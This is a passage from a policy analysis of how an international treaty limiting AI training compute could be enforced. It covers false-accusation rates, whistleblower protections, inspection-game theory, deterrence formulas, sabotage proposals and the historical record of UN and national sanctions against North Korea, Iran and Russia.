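Hardly anyone from the Soviet programme came forward, which is a problem for the idea that AI projects are too big to keep secret. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited with building well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many construction workers and suppliers, any of whom might talk, but the Soviet programme had far more people. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI may reduce the number of staff a project needs, and so the number of possible informants.

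Intelligence agencies can also report a programme that doesn't exist. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, showed the Security Council satellite pictures and played intercepted conversations to argue that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. He described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons, relying mainly on an Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted to making the story up. After the invasion, American-led search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

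Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, inspectors were in the country checking American claims about its weapons. That March, Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States invaded within two weeks anyway, but the inspectors' findings gave other governments a reason to doubt its case. Without inspections, a country wrongly accused of a secret AI training run would have no such findings to cite in its defence.

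The episode also makes any later referral harder. A government that shows the Council satellite photographs of a data center will be asking members to trust the same kind of evidence, perhaps from the same agencies.

### What protects an AI whistleblower?

Insiders are the most likely source of information about what a model does and how its developers trained it, so it matters whether the law protects them. California has the most specific American law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It forbids developers of the largest models from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The protection covers only employees who work on assessing or managing serious safety incidents.

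The act would leave several gaps in whistleblower protection under a compute treaty. It applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the drafts. It would not protect a chip technician who noticed an unregistered cluster, or anyone who took the evidence to a foreign government. Senators of both parties introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025.

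The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office had already opened a confidential reporting channel. But the AI Act excludes systems used solely for military or national security purposes, and the directive leaves the protection of classified information to national law. The EU protections therefore do not extend to whistleblowers in a secret state programme.

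Domestic law will do little to protect an engineer whose own government is the violator, so help has to come from abroad. Scher suggests secure, anonymous channels and asylum that extends to the whistleblower's family. He also points to a US financial regulator that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Large rewards could also attract false reports, which would be hard to tell from true ones without inspectors.

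### Why most accusations could be wrong

Suppose 200 states join a compute limit and 5 percent of them, or ten, are cheating. Outside monitoring flags 80 percent of the cheaters, which is eight. It also wrongly flags 10 percent of the 190 honest states, which is 19. Only eight of the 27 accusations, or about 30 percent, are correct.

The numbers are invented, but whenever cheating is rare, even a small error rate among the many honest states can produce more false accusations than correct ones. A Council member who knew only that the monitors had flagged a country would be right to doubt its guilt, even though the monitors catch four out of five cheats.

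Reducing false alarms would make accusations much more reliable. If monitors wrongly flagged only 1 percent of honest states, about 81 percent of accusations would be right. Accusers could also wait for a second source. If that source had the original error rates and was independent of the first, 77 percent of double-flagged states would be guilty, but accusers would miss 36 percent of the cheats instead of 20 percent. Independence is also hard to judge from outside. Powell cited four sources for the mobile laboratories, but Curveball was the main one, and American defence intelligence had already marked another as a fabricator.

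How often a flag is right also depends on how likely the state was to be cheating beforehand. If the chance was already even, a flag from the original monitoring would be right 89 percent of the time. So an accuser with good reasons to watch one country can be fairly confident, but it has to persuade governments that do not share its suspicions. Inspectors could visit all 27 flagged states and clear most of the 19 innocent ones. Without inspections, an honest government has to prove that it has no hidden cluster, and it cannot fully prove that by being open about its known sites.

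### What negotiators did in 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. They could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space from a distance, but could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviets offered no more than three. The three governments left underground tests out of their 1963 treaty, which banned the other kinds and needed no inspectors.

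After the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and radioactive fallout declined. But they moved their tests underground and carried out more of them after the treaty than before it, so the treaty did little to slow the development of new weapons.

An AI treaty could likewise ban only what outsiders can detect. One way is to raise the limit to 10^26 FLOP. At the earlier speed, 10,000 H100s would need nearly four months to reach that total and 1,000 would need more than three years, so a violator would need a large cluster or a long time. But states could then legally train models with a hundred times the compute that the current drafts allow, and a violator could still hide a forbidden run among a large data center's ordinary work.

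A ban on unregistered sites above 10 megawatts would come closer to the bargain in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The building itself would be the violation, so an accuser would need to show only that it exists, contains AI chips and is missing from the register. States could still train whatever they liked at registered sites.

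## When would the threat of referral deter a state?

The risk that outsiders will find an unregistered data center deters its owner only if the owner expects to suffer when it is found. The American strategist Fred Iklé argued the same about nuclear testing before the first test ban treaty. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) wrote that the risk of detection will not deter a violator that expects to gain more from cheating than it will lose from the consequences. His January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs* posed the question in its title, "After Detection—What?"

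Iklé later ran the American government's arms control agency. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question*, summarises his answers. A government considering cheating may believe it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Under a compute limit, it could discourage a reaction by finding a permanent member of the Security Council to veto sanctions, circumvent one by smuggling chips, or absorb one by enduring the sanctions. Iklé expected sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also thought they would be hard to keep up, because the injured country would care more about other policies. He had little faith in world opinion, because people forget.

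### What sanctions would have to cost

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker put the same idea into a formula for crime. Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. For someone indifferent to risk, the expected punishment is its severity multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

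With a referral, several things have to happen before the punishment, so the chance of punishment is a product of several chances. The threat deters a state if:

B < d × r × v × S

B is what the state gains from the violation. d is the chance that somebody detects it, r is the chance that the evidence then supports a referral, and v is the chance that the Council then acts. S is the harm the sanctions would do to the violator, beyond that of any sanctions already in place. All five values are the violator's own estimates, so a government that wrongly thinks it won't be detected will cheat anyway.

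The numbers in the table are invented. The last column is 1 divided by the product of the three chances.

| Situation | d | r | v | Sanctions must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection, divided Council | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 17 times the gain |
| Inspection, divided Council | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 6 times the gain |
| No inspection, reliable Council | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4 times the gain |
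| Inspection, reliable Council | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 times the gain |
| Violator is a permanent member | Any | Any | 0 | No amount is enough |

In the top row, the violator has a 6 percent chance of punishment. Sanctions that would cost it $150 billion therefore deter it only if it expects to gain less than $9 billion.

A reliable Council helps more than inspection in this example because v starts out lowest. But inspection would probably raise v too, since inspectors' findings seem to persuade elected members of the Council. It would not if the accused state were a permanent member.

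Becker noted that a state can save money on policing by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more harshly. He thought this might explain the severe sentences in English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when the chance of conviction was low. The Council has much less room to increase penalties. If a government expects a forbidden model to bring it military dominance, there may be no trade sanction that would cost it seventeen times what that dominance is worth.

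False accusations weaken the threat further. A state that might be sanctioned anyway has less reason to obey the treaty, so deterrence depends on how much cheating adds to its risk. Suppose outside monitors flag a cheater half the time and an honest state a tenth of the time, and the Council cannot tell the two apart. Then d is effectively 0.4, and the sanctions in the top row have to cost 21 times the gain instead of 17. Inspectors who cleared innocent states would remove most of this effect.

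### Sanctions that arrive after the model

People and governments usually care less about a cost the longer they can put it off. Suppose a government counts a cost as 10 percent smaller for each year of delay. In the top row of the table, S would then have to be 26 times the gain if sanctions took four years and four months, as they did after the exposure of Iran's plant at Natanz. It would have to be 69 times the gain if sanctions took thirteen and a half years, the time between North Korea's first referral and its first sanctions.

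A training run is far shorter than either delay. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model took less than two months, and the ten thousand chips in the earlier army-base example needed twelve days. Even the 15 months between the IAEA Board's finding against Iran in June 2025 and its referral in September 2026 would be long enough to train a model, use it and start on the next one.

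Discounting probably understates the problem. By the time the Council votes, the violator may be using the model to earn money or strengthen its army, which makes the sanctions easier to bear. The leader who ordered the run may have left office. Other governments also have less reason to bear the burden of sanctions that can no longer prevent anything. The violator can foresee this, so it lowers its estimate of v.

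The formula assumes that a punished state keeps what it gained. This is realistic for AI, because a finished model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy, and no outsider could confirm that the last copy was gone. If punishment did take away the gain, the sanctions in the top row would still have to cost 16 times the gain, instead of 17. Taking away the gain is a strong deterrent only when the violator is likely to get caught. With both inspection and a reliable Council, the sanctions would have to cost only about 0.4 times the gain.

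### Enforcers also respond to incentives

The formula treats the chances of detection and Council action as fixed, like the chance of rain. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after a man who believes he is alone on his island. Unlike rain, police patrols depend on what people do, such as how many drivers speed.

Suppose checking on a rival takes 1 unit of a country's resources, and catching a violation is worth 10. If the rival cheats more than 10 percent of the time, checking is worthwhile and the country does more of it, so the rival cheats less. Below 10 percent, checking isn't worthwhile, so the country does less of it. The balance is at 10 percent whatever the penalty, which only affects how often the country checks. At the balance, the country checks a quarter of the time if the penalty is four times the violator's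 gain, and an eighth of the time if it is eight times the gain.

Tsebelis includes international economic sanctions among his examples. Heavy sanctions also hurt the countries that apply them, which lose trade and perhaps an ally. If doubling S made the Council half as likely to vote for sanctions, the violator's expected loss would stay the same.

This result is controversial, and *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) re-examines it with evolutionary game theory. The result also holds only if neither side can commit itself first. If enforcers could bind themselves to a rate of checking and a penalty, a higher penalty would deter more. Snapback was a commitment of this kind, since the sanctions on Iran would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended.

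von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, shows how much even a few checks can achieve. An inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer series of periods, and the other side can count the visits already used. Take the case of four periods and a party that wants to cheat once, which loses as much if caught as it would have gained. With no visits it cheats freely and gets the full gain. By von Stengel's formula, one visit at an unpredictable time cuts its expected gain to 60 percent of that, two visits to 27 percent and three to 7 percent.

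If the inspector can commit to a random schedule in advance, the inspected party complies even more, obeying the rules as long as any visits remain. Once none remain, it can cheat without risk. A compute limit without inspectors begins with no visits left, although foreign intelligence provides some check. Von Stengel's model also assumes that a visit always catches a violation in progress and that no veto can block the penalty, advantages that real inspectors may lack.

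### Why governments refuse inspectors

A government can want a treaty to work and still keep inspectors out. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this as a conflict between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show the other side that a state isn't cheating, but the same information may help the other side win a war, in which case the inspected state is safer without the deal.

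Their clearest case is Iraq after 1991. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the war of 2003.

Coe and Vaynman also work out when a deal without inspection, which they call a closed deal, can survive. In each period, a cheating state has a chance λ of completing the banned weapon. If it fails, its rival has a chance τ of noticing the attempt. Completion is visible to everyone, so the total chance of discovery is λ + τ(1 − λ). If the rival discovers cheating, it withdraws whatever it was offering in return for restraint. A closed deal works if this threat outweighs the expected benefit of the weapon.

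The deterrence model does not fit a forbidden AI model very well. With invented values of 0.5 for λ and 0.2 for τ, the chance of discovery is 60 percent. But a government could use a completed AI model in secret. Discovery would then depend on intelligence alone, and the chance would fall to 20 percent. The deterrence model also leaves out false alarms.

The great powers limited large warships between the world wars because spies could count them. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be much harder to limit, since they are not large objects that look different from civilian ones. A FLOP limit is hard to enforce for the same reason, while a ban on large unregistered data centers is closer to the warship agreements.

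How dangerous an inspection is to a state depends on what else is at the site. A privately owned data center in a country with a free press has few military secrets to expose, but a state-backed laboratory on an army base may have many. The projects that most need inspection are therefore the ones whose governments have the most reason to refuse it. If inspectors could learn only how the chips were used, this conflict would disappear, and in Coe and Vaynman's model a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

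Their work also suggests that a strict treaty is harder to police than a loose one. An extra nuclear weapon adds little for a country that is allowed a hundred, but a single weapon would give a country a large advantage if no one else had any. Similarly, the temptation to break a compute limit grows as other states comply, because if all of them stopped at 10^24 FLOP, the first state to go well beyond it might gain an unusually large lead.

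### Why a referral might deter anyway

The table assumes a leader who is indifferent to risk, but real leaders may be more cautious. Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to the severity of a punishment, while people who like risk respond more to its certainty. The studies he cites, covering seven kinds of serious crime in the United States, found that certainty usually mattered more. That implies the offenders liked risk, though governments may not. If a leader weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, sanctions in the top row need to cost only about 8 times the gain to deter a violation.

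But caution can also lead a state to break the treaty. A leader who believes that a rival is secretly building a more powerful system may think obeying is riskier than cheating. To deter that leader, the threat of sanctions has to outweigh the fear of the rival, and without inspectors nobody can offer much reassurance that the rival is complying.

A serious AI programme would probably also need more than one forbidden run. If each run had an independent 50 percent chance of detection, outsiders would have an 87.5 percent chance of detecting at least one of three. That would cut the required cost from 17 times the programme's total gain to between 9 and 10 times. The chances would not be independent in practice, because a site hidden well enough to escape notice once may escape it again.

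A referral can do some damage even without a Council vote. A company named in the letter to the Council could lose foreign customers, and its bank or chip supplier might drop it to avoid trouble later. Its managers may therefore fear an accusation much more than their government does and resist or delay the project, especially if the company sells a lot abroad. But the government could compensate the company for its losses or move the work to a military laboratory that has no customers.

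A government's reputation matters too, because other states might become less willing to sign agreements with it. This is the main pressure on a permanent member. No one knows how much a leader would give up to protect that reputation, and Iklé's remark about short memories is a reason not to expect too much.

Referral could also give other governments legal and political cover for sanctions of their own. Suppose that whenever the Council fails to act, there is an even chance that a group of countries will impose sanctions half as costly as the UN's would have been. The expected punishment then doubles, and to deter a state, full UN sanctions would have to cost it about 8 times the gain instead of 17. The change is largest for a permanent member, which no penalty could deter when sanctions depended entirely on the Council. The figure for such a state is now about 13 times the gain. This is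 the best argument for making a referral even when a veto is certain. However, governments can impose national sanctions without a referral, so only the sanctions they would not otherwise have imposed count as its effect.

Some testimony suggests that threatened sanctions can work. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the US negotiator in the North Korean crisis of the 1990s, said sanctions were instrumental in getting North Korea's leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted. The Council had not imposed any at the time, and China had made clear that it would not accept them. But North Korea was also going to receive fuel oil and new reactors, and Gallucci had an interest in the policy's success, so we can't tell from his account how much the threat contributed.

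Roberts is more pessimistic about the Council itself. In 1992 its permanent members declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace, which seemed to promise firmer enforcement. By 2001 they were divided over Iraq and had done little about North Korea. Roberts also notes that a violation may threaten only a few of a treaty's members. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's weapons, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. A secret AI project might worry more countries if they believed it could escape human control, but most would have little reason to get involved if they saw it as part of a contest between two great powers.

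### Leaving the treaty in return

The simplest punishment that needs no Council vote is for the other side to stop obeying the treaty too. Aarne and Petrie (2025) calculate when this threat would be enough to deter cheating, in *Part III* of a series on AI chips that can prove what their owners have used them for. In their model, if either of two great powers cheats and the other finds out, both abandon the treaty and race.

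They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and losing the race a value of 0. The race may also end in a catastrophe for both, such as losing control of AI, which they value at 0 too. A state has no reason to cheat if:

U × (1 − c) × w < 1

If the value of winning the race (U) is 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe (c) is 10 percent, a state gains by cheating only if its chance of winning if there is no catastrophe (w) is above 74 percent. Aarne and Petrie think a good verification system could detect cheating early enough to keep w below that.

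Without inspectors, the cheater could build up a longer lead before anyone noticed. If that raised its chance of winning to 80 percent, cheating would be worth 1.08, slightly more than cooperation. The result also depends on how much a government wants to win. If U is 2, cheating is worth more than cooperation whenever the chance of winning is above 56 percent. If the risk of catastrophe is also much higher, at 33 percent, the threshold goes back up to about 75 percent.

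Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that in their model, defeat by a rival is as bad as a global catastrophe. A government that would much rather lose to a rival than see everyone destroyed would find cheating somewhat more tempting than the formula implies. The threat also makes sense mainly between great powers. If a mid-sized country trained a forbidden model, the United States and China would hardly respond by releasing each other from the treaty.

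Iklé pointed out that if a punishment only restores the old situation, the cheater gets ahead when nobody notices and is no worse off than before when somebody does, or as he put it, "heads you lose, tails we're even". He thought a deterrent had to leave the violator worse off than if there had been no treaty, so the injured country must be ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

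With AI, that race could start almost at once. Aarne and Petrie warn that states under a treaty based only on verification would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips, which they could use for forbidden training as soon as the treaty collapsed. The threat of withdrawal is therefore frightening, but carrying it out is also unattractive. A violator may reasonably bet that the other side will overlook a small breach rather than end the treaty over it.

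### Sabotage and military strikes

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project, first with covert cyber attacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centers. Each state would hold back because it expected the others to wreck its attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

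Sabotage, unlike sanctions, can take away the gain from a violation. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this deterrence by denial, which stops a project from succeeding, and contrasts it with deterrence by punishment, which penalizes the state for pursuing it. The team's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, allows both, up to the destruction of AI infrastructure.

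A saboteur can act without nine votes, but it must find the project in time. An attack during a twelve-day training run could prevent the model from being completed. After the run, the developer can copy the model to another site, so destroying the building would mainly delay the next model. Sabotage therefore requires earlier and more precise intelligence than a referral does. MIRI's team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring even with inspectors and tracking of chip supplies. Even the lower figure would be enough for a forbidden run.

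The threat also has to be believable. MIRI's team expects that leaders convinced that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would threaten another country's data centers, even at the risk of military retaliation. It accepts that governments are not convinced of this today. A leader only moderately worried about AI would be unlikely to start a war over a training run, and a potential violator would know that.

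In 2001, Roberts argued that unilateral American force against weapons programmes in Iraq and North Korea would stiffen Russian and Chinese resistance, anger allies, and make it harder to assemble a coalition against the next violator. He also thought it could reassure America's allies and discourage other states from acquiring the same weapons. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, so an attack on a data center would probably itself breach international law.

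Cyber sabotage carries less risk than bombing, but it is easier to misread. The victim may not know whether a failure was an accident, who caused it, or whether the intruders are also inside its military networks. If it expects bombs to follow, it has a reason to move its chips underground, shut out inspectors, or strike first. False accusations are also more dangerous when they can lead to an air strike, which can't be reversed the way Council sanctions can.

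Force is easiest to use against a weak state with no powerful allies, which is also the kind of state that the Council is most likely to sanction. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, so a government that wanted to use force when a veto had blocked sanctions would have to threaten a nuclear power or a country protected by one.

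## How well do sanctions work against governments and the firms they back?

When force is too dangerous to use, sanctions are the main threat a violator faces, so it matters how often they change a government's mind. Researchers have counted cases for four decades and still disagree about the success rate, mostly because they define success differently.

### Four attempts to count

The economist Gary Hufbauer and his co-authors published the first large count of sanctions episodes in 1985 and have kept adding to it. *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, a later summary by Hufbauer, puts the success rate at about a third of 224 episodes between 1914 and 2014. He admits that the standard is lenient, since an episode counts as a success if the countries imposing sanctions got at least part of what they wanted and the sanctions contributed substantially.

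The success rate depends heavily on the goal and the target. Since 1970, sanctions with modest aims, such as freeing a political prisoner, worked in 16 of 35 episodes. Those with the hardest aims, which include weakening a country's military and forcing other major policy changes, worked in 15 of 53. Sanctions worked 46 percent of the time against countries that had been on cordial terms with the sender and 18 percent of the time against antagonists. Democracies gave in more often than autocracies. Successful sanctions took 4.4 years on average. When the aim was ambitious, they cost the target nearly ten times as much as failed ones did.

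In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape reexamined an earlier edition of the same data, in which Hufbauer's team had found 40 successes among 115 cases. He counted only five of the 40 as successes. He attributed 18 to the direct or indirect use of force, and in eight more he found no evidence that the target had made the concession. Six did not fit his definition of economic sanctions, and he could not decide about three. His recount cuts the success rate from about a third to 4 percent.

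Much of the gap comes from the two sides defining success differently. Hufbauer credits sanctions that contributed to the result, even if military force did too, while Pape credits only what sanctions achieved alone. Pape's test better fits a secret training run, where sanctions would probably have to work alone. It is a strict test, though, because it excludes cases where force and economic pressure worked together.

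Neither count covers UN sanctions separately. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials, studied 63 episodes from 23 UN sanctions regimes, starting in 1991. *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (Biersteker, 2015) explains that the group scored three purposes separately. Coercing a target means getting it to change its behaviour. Constraining it means cutting off money, weapons or other goods, or raising its costs until it has to change its strategy. Signalling means publicly marking it as having broken an international norm.

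| Purpose | Effective | Mixed | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Constrain | 27% | 17% | 56% |
| Signal | 27% | 30% | 43% |

In seven episodes, all in Iran or North Korea, the Council's main aim was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The consortium rated none of them effective for any purpose. This is a bad sign for enforcing a compute limit through sanctions, though two very stubborn countries are a small sample. UN sanctions did much better at constraining terrorists, and after 2001 al-Qaida could hardly move money through ordinary banks.

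The consortium's scores also can't isolate what the UN contributed, because individual countries had their own sanctions in place in 63 percent of the episodes and military force was used in 55 percent.

The largest collection of sanctions cases is now the Global Sanctions Data Base, whose fourth release covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*). *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) uses the database to compare outcomes by goal. Of 455 cases meant to defend human rights, about 40 percent ended in total or partial success and 15 percent in failure, and most of the rest were still running. Sanctions meant to prevent a war succeeded more often than those meant to end one. But the outcomes come from public documents and announcements by the countries that imposed the sanctions, and a government that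 wants to drop a failed policy has a reason to call it a success.

### The cases that never happened

Counts of imposed sanctions leave out the governments that were deterred by the threat of them. Suppose 100 governments consider a forbidden project, and 60 drop the idea because they fear sanctions. The other 40 think they can cope with sanctions and go ahead. The Council sanctions all 40, and four give in. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 10 percent, although sanctions stopped 64 of the 100 projects.

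Sanctions look much more effective when threats are counted too. Felbermayr and colleagues report that in a dataset covering both threats and impositions, targets changed their policies in over half the cases. Threats worked better when the demand was precise and the expected cost was high. Governments therefore have a reason to impose even sanctions that will probably fail, because targets stop fearing threats that are never carried out.

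Unspoken threats may work better still, but they are almost impossible to count, because a government that was too afraid of sanctions to start a weapons programme looks the same as one that never wanted the weapon.

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014) tried to get around this problem for nuclear weapons by comparing countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and looking closely at South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s the United States passed laws threatening sanctions against states that sought the bomb. He found that the threat deterred states from starting weapons programmes if they depended heavily on the United States for trade and security, but it did not halt programmes already under way. From then on, only inward-looking regimes with little to lose tried to get the bomb, and these were the regimes that ended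 up under sanctions, which would explain why the visible record is so poor.

According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. American threats probably do not explain the whole decline, because other things changed over the same decades, including the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections. Still, specialists have found Miller's emphasis on US sanctions convincing, including Julia MacDonald, who wrote about his later book in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars.

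The finding may not apply to independent powers, because it comes from countries that depended on the United States. South Korea had American troops on its soil and Taiwan needed American weapons, so the United States could threaten to withdraw support that neither could easily replace. It has no such leverage over China or Russia, and it will not sanction itself. The United States also made these threats alone and under its own laws, so no other country could veto them.

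A mid-sized American ally might well be deterred in the same way from breaking a compute limit if the United States wanted to enforce one, but in September 2026 the United States told the Council that it wanted no such controls. American leverage over its allies may also be weakening. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) expects sanctions to become less useful against nuclear proliferation as countries learn to soften their impact and American financial dominance erodes.

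### North Korea kept its bomb and found new income

North Korea is a hard test of sanctions because the UN Security Council kept adding them for eleven years without a veto. The early measures mostly covered weapons, related technology and luxury goods. In 2016 and 2017 the Council targeted the wider economy, banning exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capping oil imports.

North Korea continued its weapons programme, testing five more nuclear devices between 2009 and 2017. By 2017 it had also flown missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. It left the six-country disarmament talks in 2009, which Biersteker gives as an example of new sanctions hindering negotiation.

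The later sanctions did hurt North Korea's economy. According to Chinese customs figures, China's imports from North Korea fell by 88 percent in 2018. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5 percent in 2017 and 4.1 percent in 2018. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle his main nuclear complex if the sanctions that had most damaged the civilian economy were lifted. He was willing to bargain for relief, but he offered only that one site, not his weapons. Donald Trump refused, and the talks collapsed.

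North Korea then found other income, from theft and from its dealings with Russia. Its hackers stole at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, several times the roughly $200 million of goods it sold to China in all of 2018. The sanctions may have slowed its nuclear programme, since nobody knows how many more warheads it would have built with free access to world trade. But they did not stop the programme at any stage, even when North Korea had tested only one device.

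### Iran bargained, within limits

The Congressional Research Service judged that sanctions evidently slowed Iran's nuclear programme before the 2015 deal, but Iran's ability to produce material for a bomb still improved. Iran was running its first linked set of 164 centrifuges in spring 2006, and by late 2013 it had installed about 19,000.

This is hard to reconcile with the scores from the consortium, which gave the UN sanctions on Iran no credit for constraining it. Perhaps the slowdown was too small to count, or most of it came from other measures. A reply published with Hufbauer's essay points out that sabotage and cyber attacks were slowing the programme in the same years.

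American and European sanctions also did most of the economic damage, while the UN's measures stayed fairly narrow. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States made foreign companies choose between access to its financial markets and business in Iran. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, considers the new sanctions an important change of method because they blocked payments to Iran's central bank instead of trying to stop ships. Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013.

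Hufbauer thinks the economic misery helped elect Hassan Rouhani, a comparative moderate, in 2013 and then pushed him to negotiate. In the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges by about two thirds and to keep only 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. The sanctions changed how far Iran was willing to go for a few years, but they did not persuade it to give up its enrichment industry, which the Council had repeatedly told it to suspend.

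The UN resolutions still helped. The 2010 resolution noted a possible link between Iran's energy income and its nuclear work, which gave Western governments an argument for targeting Iran's oil. This somewhat supports the idea that a referral can help governments justify national sanctions, though Russia and China first had to choose not to veto the resolution.

Iran could also earn sanctions relief in a way that an AI violator could not. Iacoviello stresses that sanctions only give a government a reason to comply if it believes that complying will end them. IAEA inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges and weigh its uranium, so both sides knew when Iran had done its part. Without inspectors, a government that deleted a forbidden model would have no way to prove it. The Council would have to either lift the sanctions on trust or keep them, and a government that expected it to keep them would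 have little reason to delete the model. The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018 while Iran was still complying, which probably made promises of relief harder to believe.

### Russia found other customers

The UN Security Council has never sanctioned Russia over Ukraine, because Russia can veto any attempt. The sanctions imposed after Russia's 2022 invasion therefore show roughly what a group of rich countries can do to a large power without the UN. Russia invaded even though Western governments had threatened severe sanctions beforehand.

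Yalcin and colleagues compared Russia's trade with many countries up to 2023, using a standard statistical model of how much trade to expect between any two economies. Trade with the sanctioning countries fell by about 24 percent relative to trade with countries that had not joined in, a drop they call relatively small. The senders differed greatly in how strict they were. American and Canadian sanctions cut trade the most, and British and Japanese ones the least. Even within the European Union, where members share one set of rules, Sweden, the Czech Republic and Poland had far larger effects than Malta, Estonia and Latvia.

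Meanwhile, Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than the model would predict from diverted goods alone, which suggests that trading with them had become cheaper. Yalcin and colleagues think Russia might have gained overall, though they urge caution with wartime data. The shift is clearest in oil. China and India's share of Russia's crude exports rose from 26 percent in 2021 to close to 75 percent in early 2023, according to research that Felbermayr and colleagues quote.

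Russia had also had eight years to prepare under the milder sanctions that Western countries had been imposing since it annexed Crimea in 2014. It used the time to find new suppliers and strengthen its defences against harsher sanctions, an effect Iacoviello describes as a kind of vaccination. A sanctions committee that adds a few names at a time would give an AI violator a similar chance to adapt.

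In 2022, sanctions scholars agreed almost unanimously that sanctions would not get Russia out of Ukraine. Most supported severe sanctions anyway, and Felbermayr and colleagues explain this by saying that sanctions might deter other governments considering an invasion. The argument is reasonable, but nobody can test it yet.

American and European coordination on sanctions has since become much rarer under the second Trump administration, according to IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs. In March 2026, after the Strait of Hormuz closed, the United States temporarily lifted some of its restrictions on Russian oil, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). The country leading the sanctions eased them because of an oil shortage unrelated to Ukraine.

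### What a government can do for a firm on the list

A private company that loses its bank and its foreign customers may go under, but one with government backing can often pass the damage on to others. After 2014 the United States cut some government-backed Russian firms off from Western capital markets. Iacoviello describes research by Keerati (2022) which found that unsanctioned Russian firms then ran short of credit and shrank more than the sanctioned ones.

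Governments can also pay the higher prices that sanctions cause. At the price in the earlier example, ten thousand H100 chips cost about $310 million. If a sanctioned laboratory had to pay smugglers double, its government would need to provide another $310 million. That is a serious sum for a company but a small one for a state that expects its military future to depend on the model.

Smuggling usually goes through front companies, which buy goods or move money for a firm they have no visible link to. Sanctions lists identify their targets by name, so investigators have to uncover each front before banks will block it, and by then its owner may have registered another. A government can make evasion much easier by issuing clean paperwork and refusing to answer foreign investigators. The consortium found that corruption and crime increased in 69 percent of its UN episodes, as one would expect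 when breaking a rule becomes very profitable.

A country under sanctions can learn to make some goods at home or buy them elsewhere. Felbermayr and colleagues cite a finding that trade sanctions on Iran raised its output in some branches of farming by up to 30 percent. Replacing complicated products takes longer, and a few, such as the most advanced AI chips, are so hard to make that one or two foreign firms supply the whole world.

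Pape argues that rulers can shift whatever harm remains onto opponents and powerless groups, and that nationalism makes many people willing to endure hardship rather than give in to foreigners. The consortium's record fits this fairly well, since authoritarian rule grew stronger in 54 percent of the UN episodes.

A larger ally's protection can do more to help a government withstand sanctions than anything the government does at home. Researchers call such an ally a "black knight". The Soviet Union supported Cuba in this way, whose government has survived decades of American embargo. An ally could supply a state-backed AI laboratory with hardware, banking and rented computing, and might also be the country that vetoes the sanctions.

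### Where outsiders still have leverage

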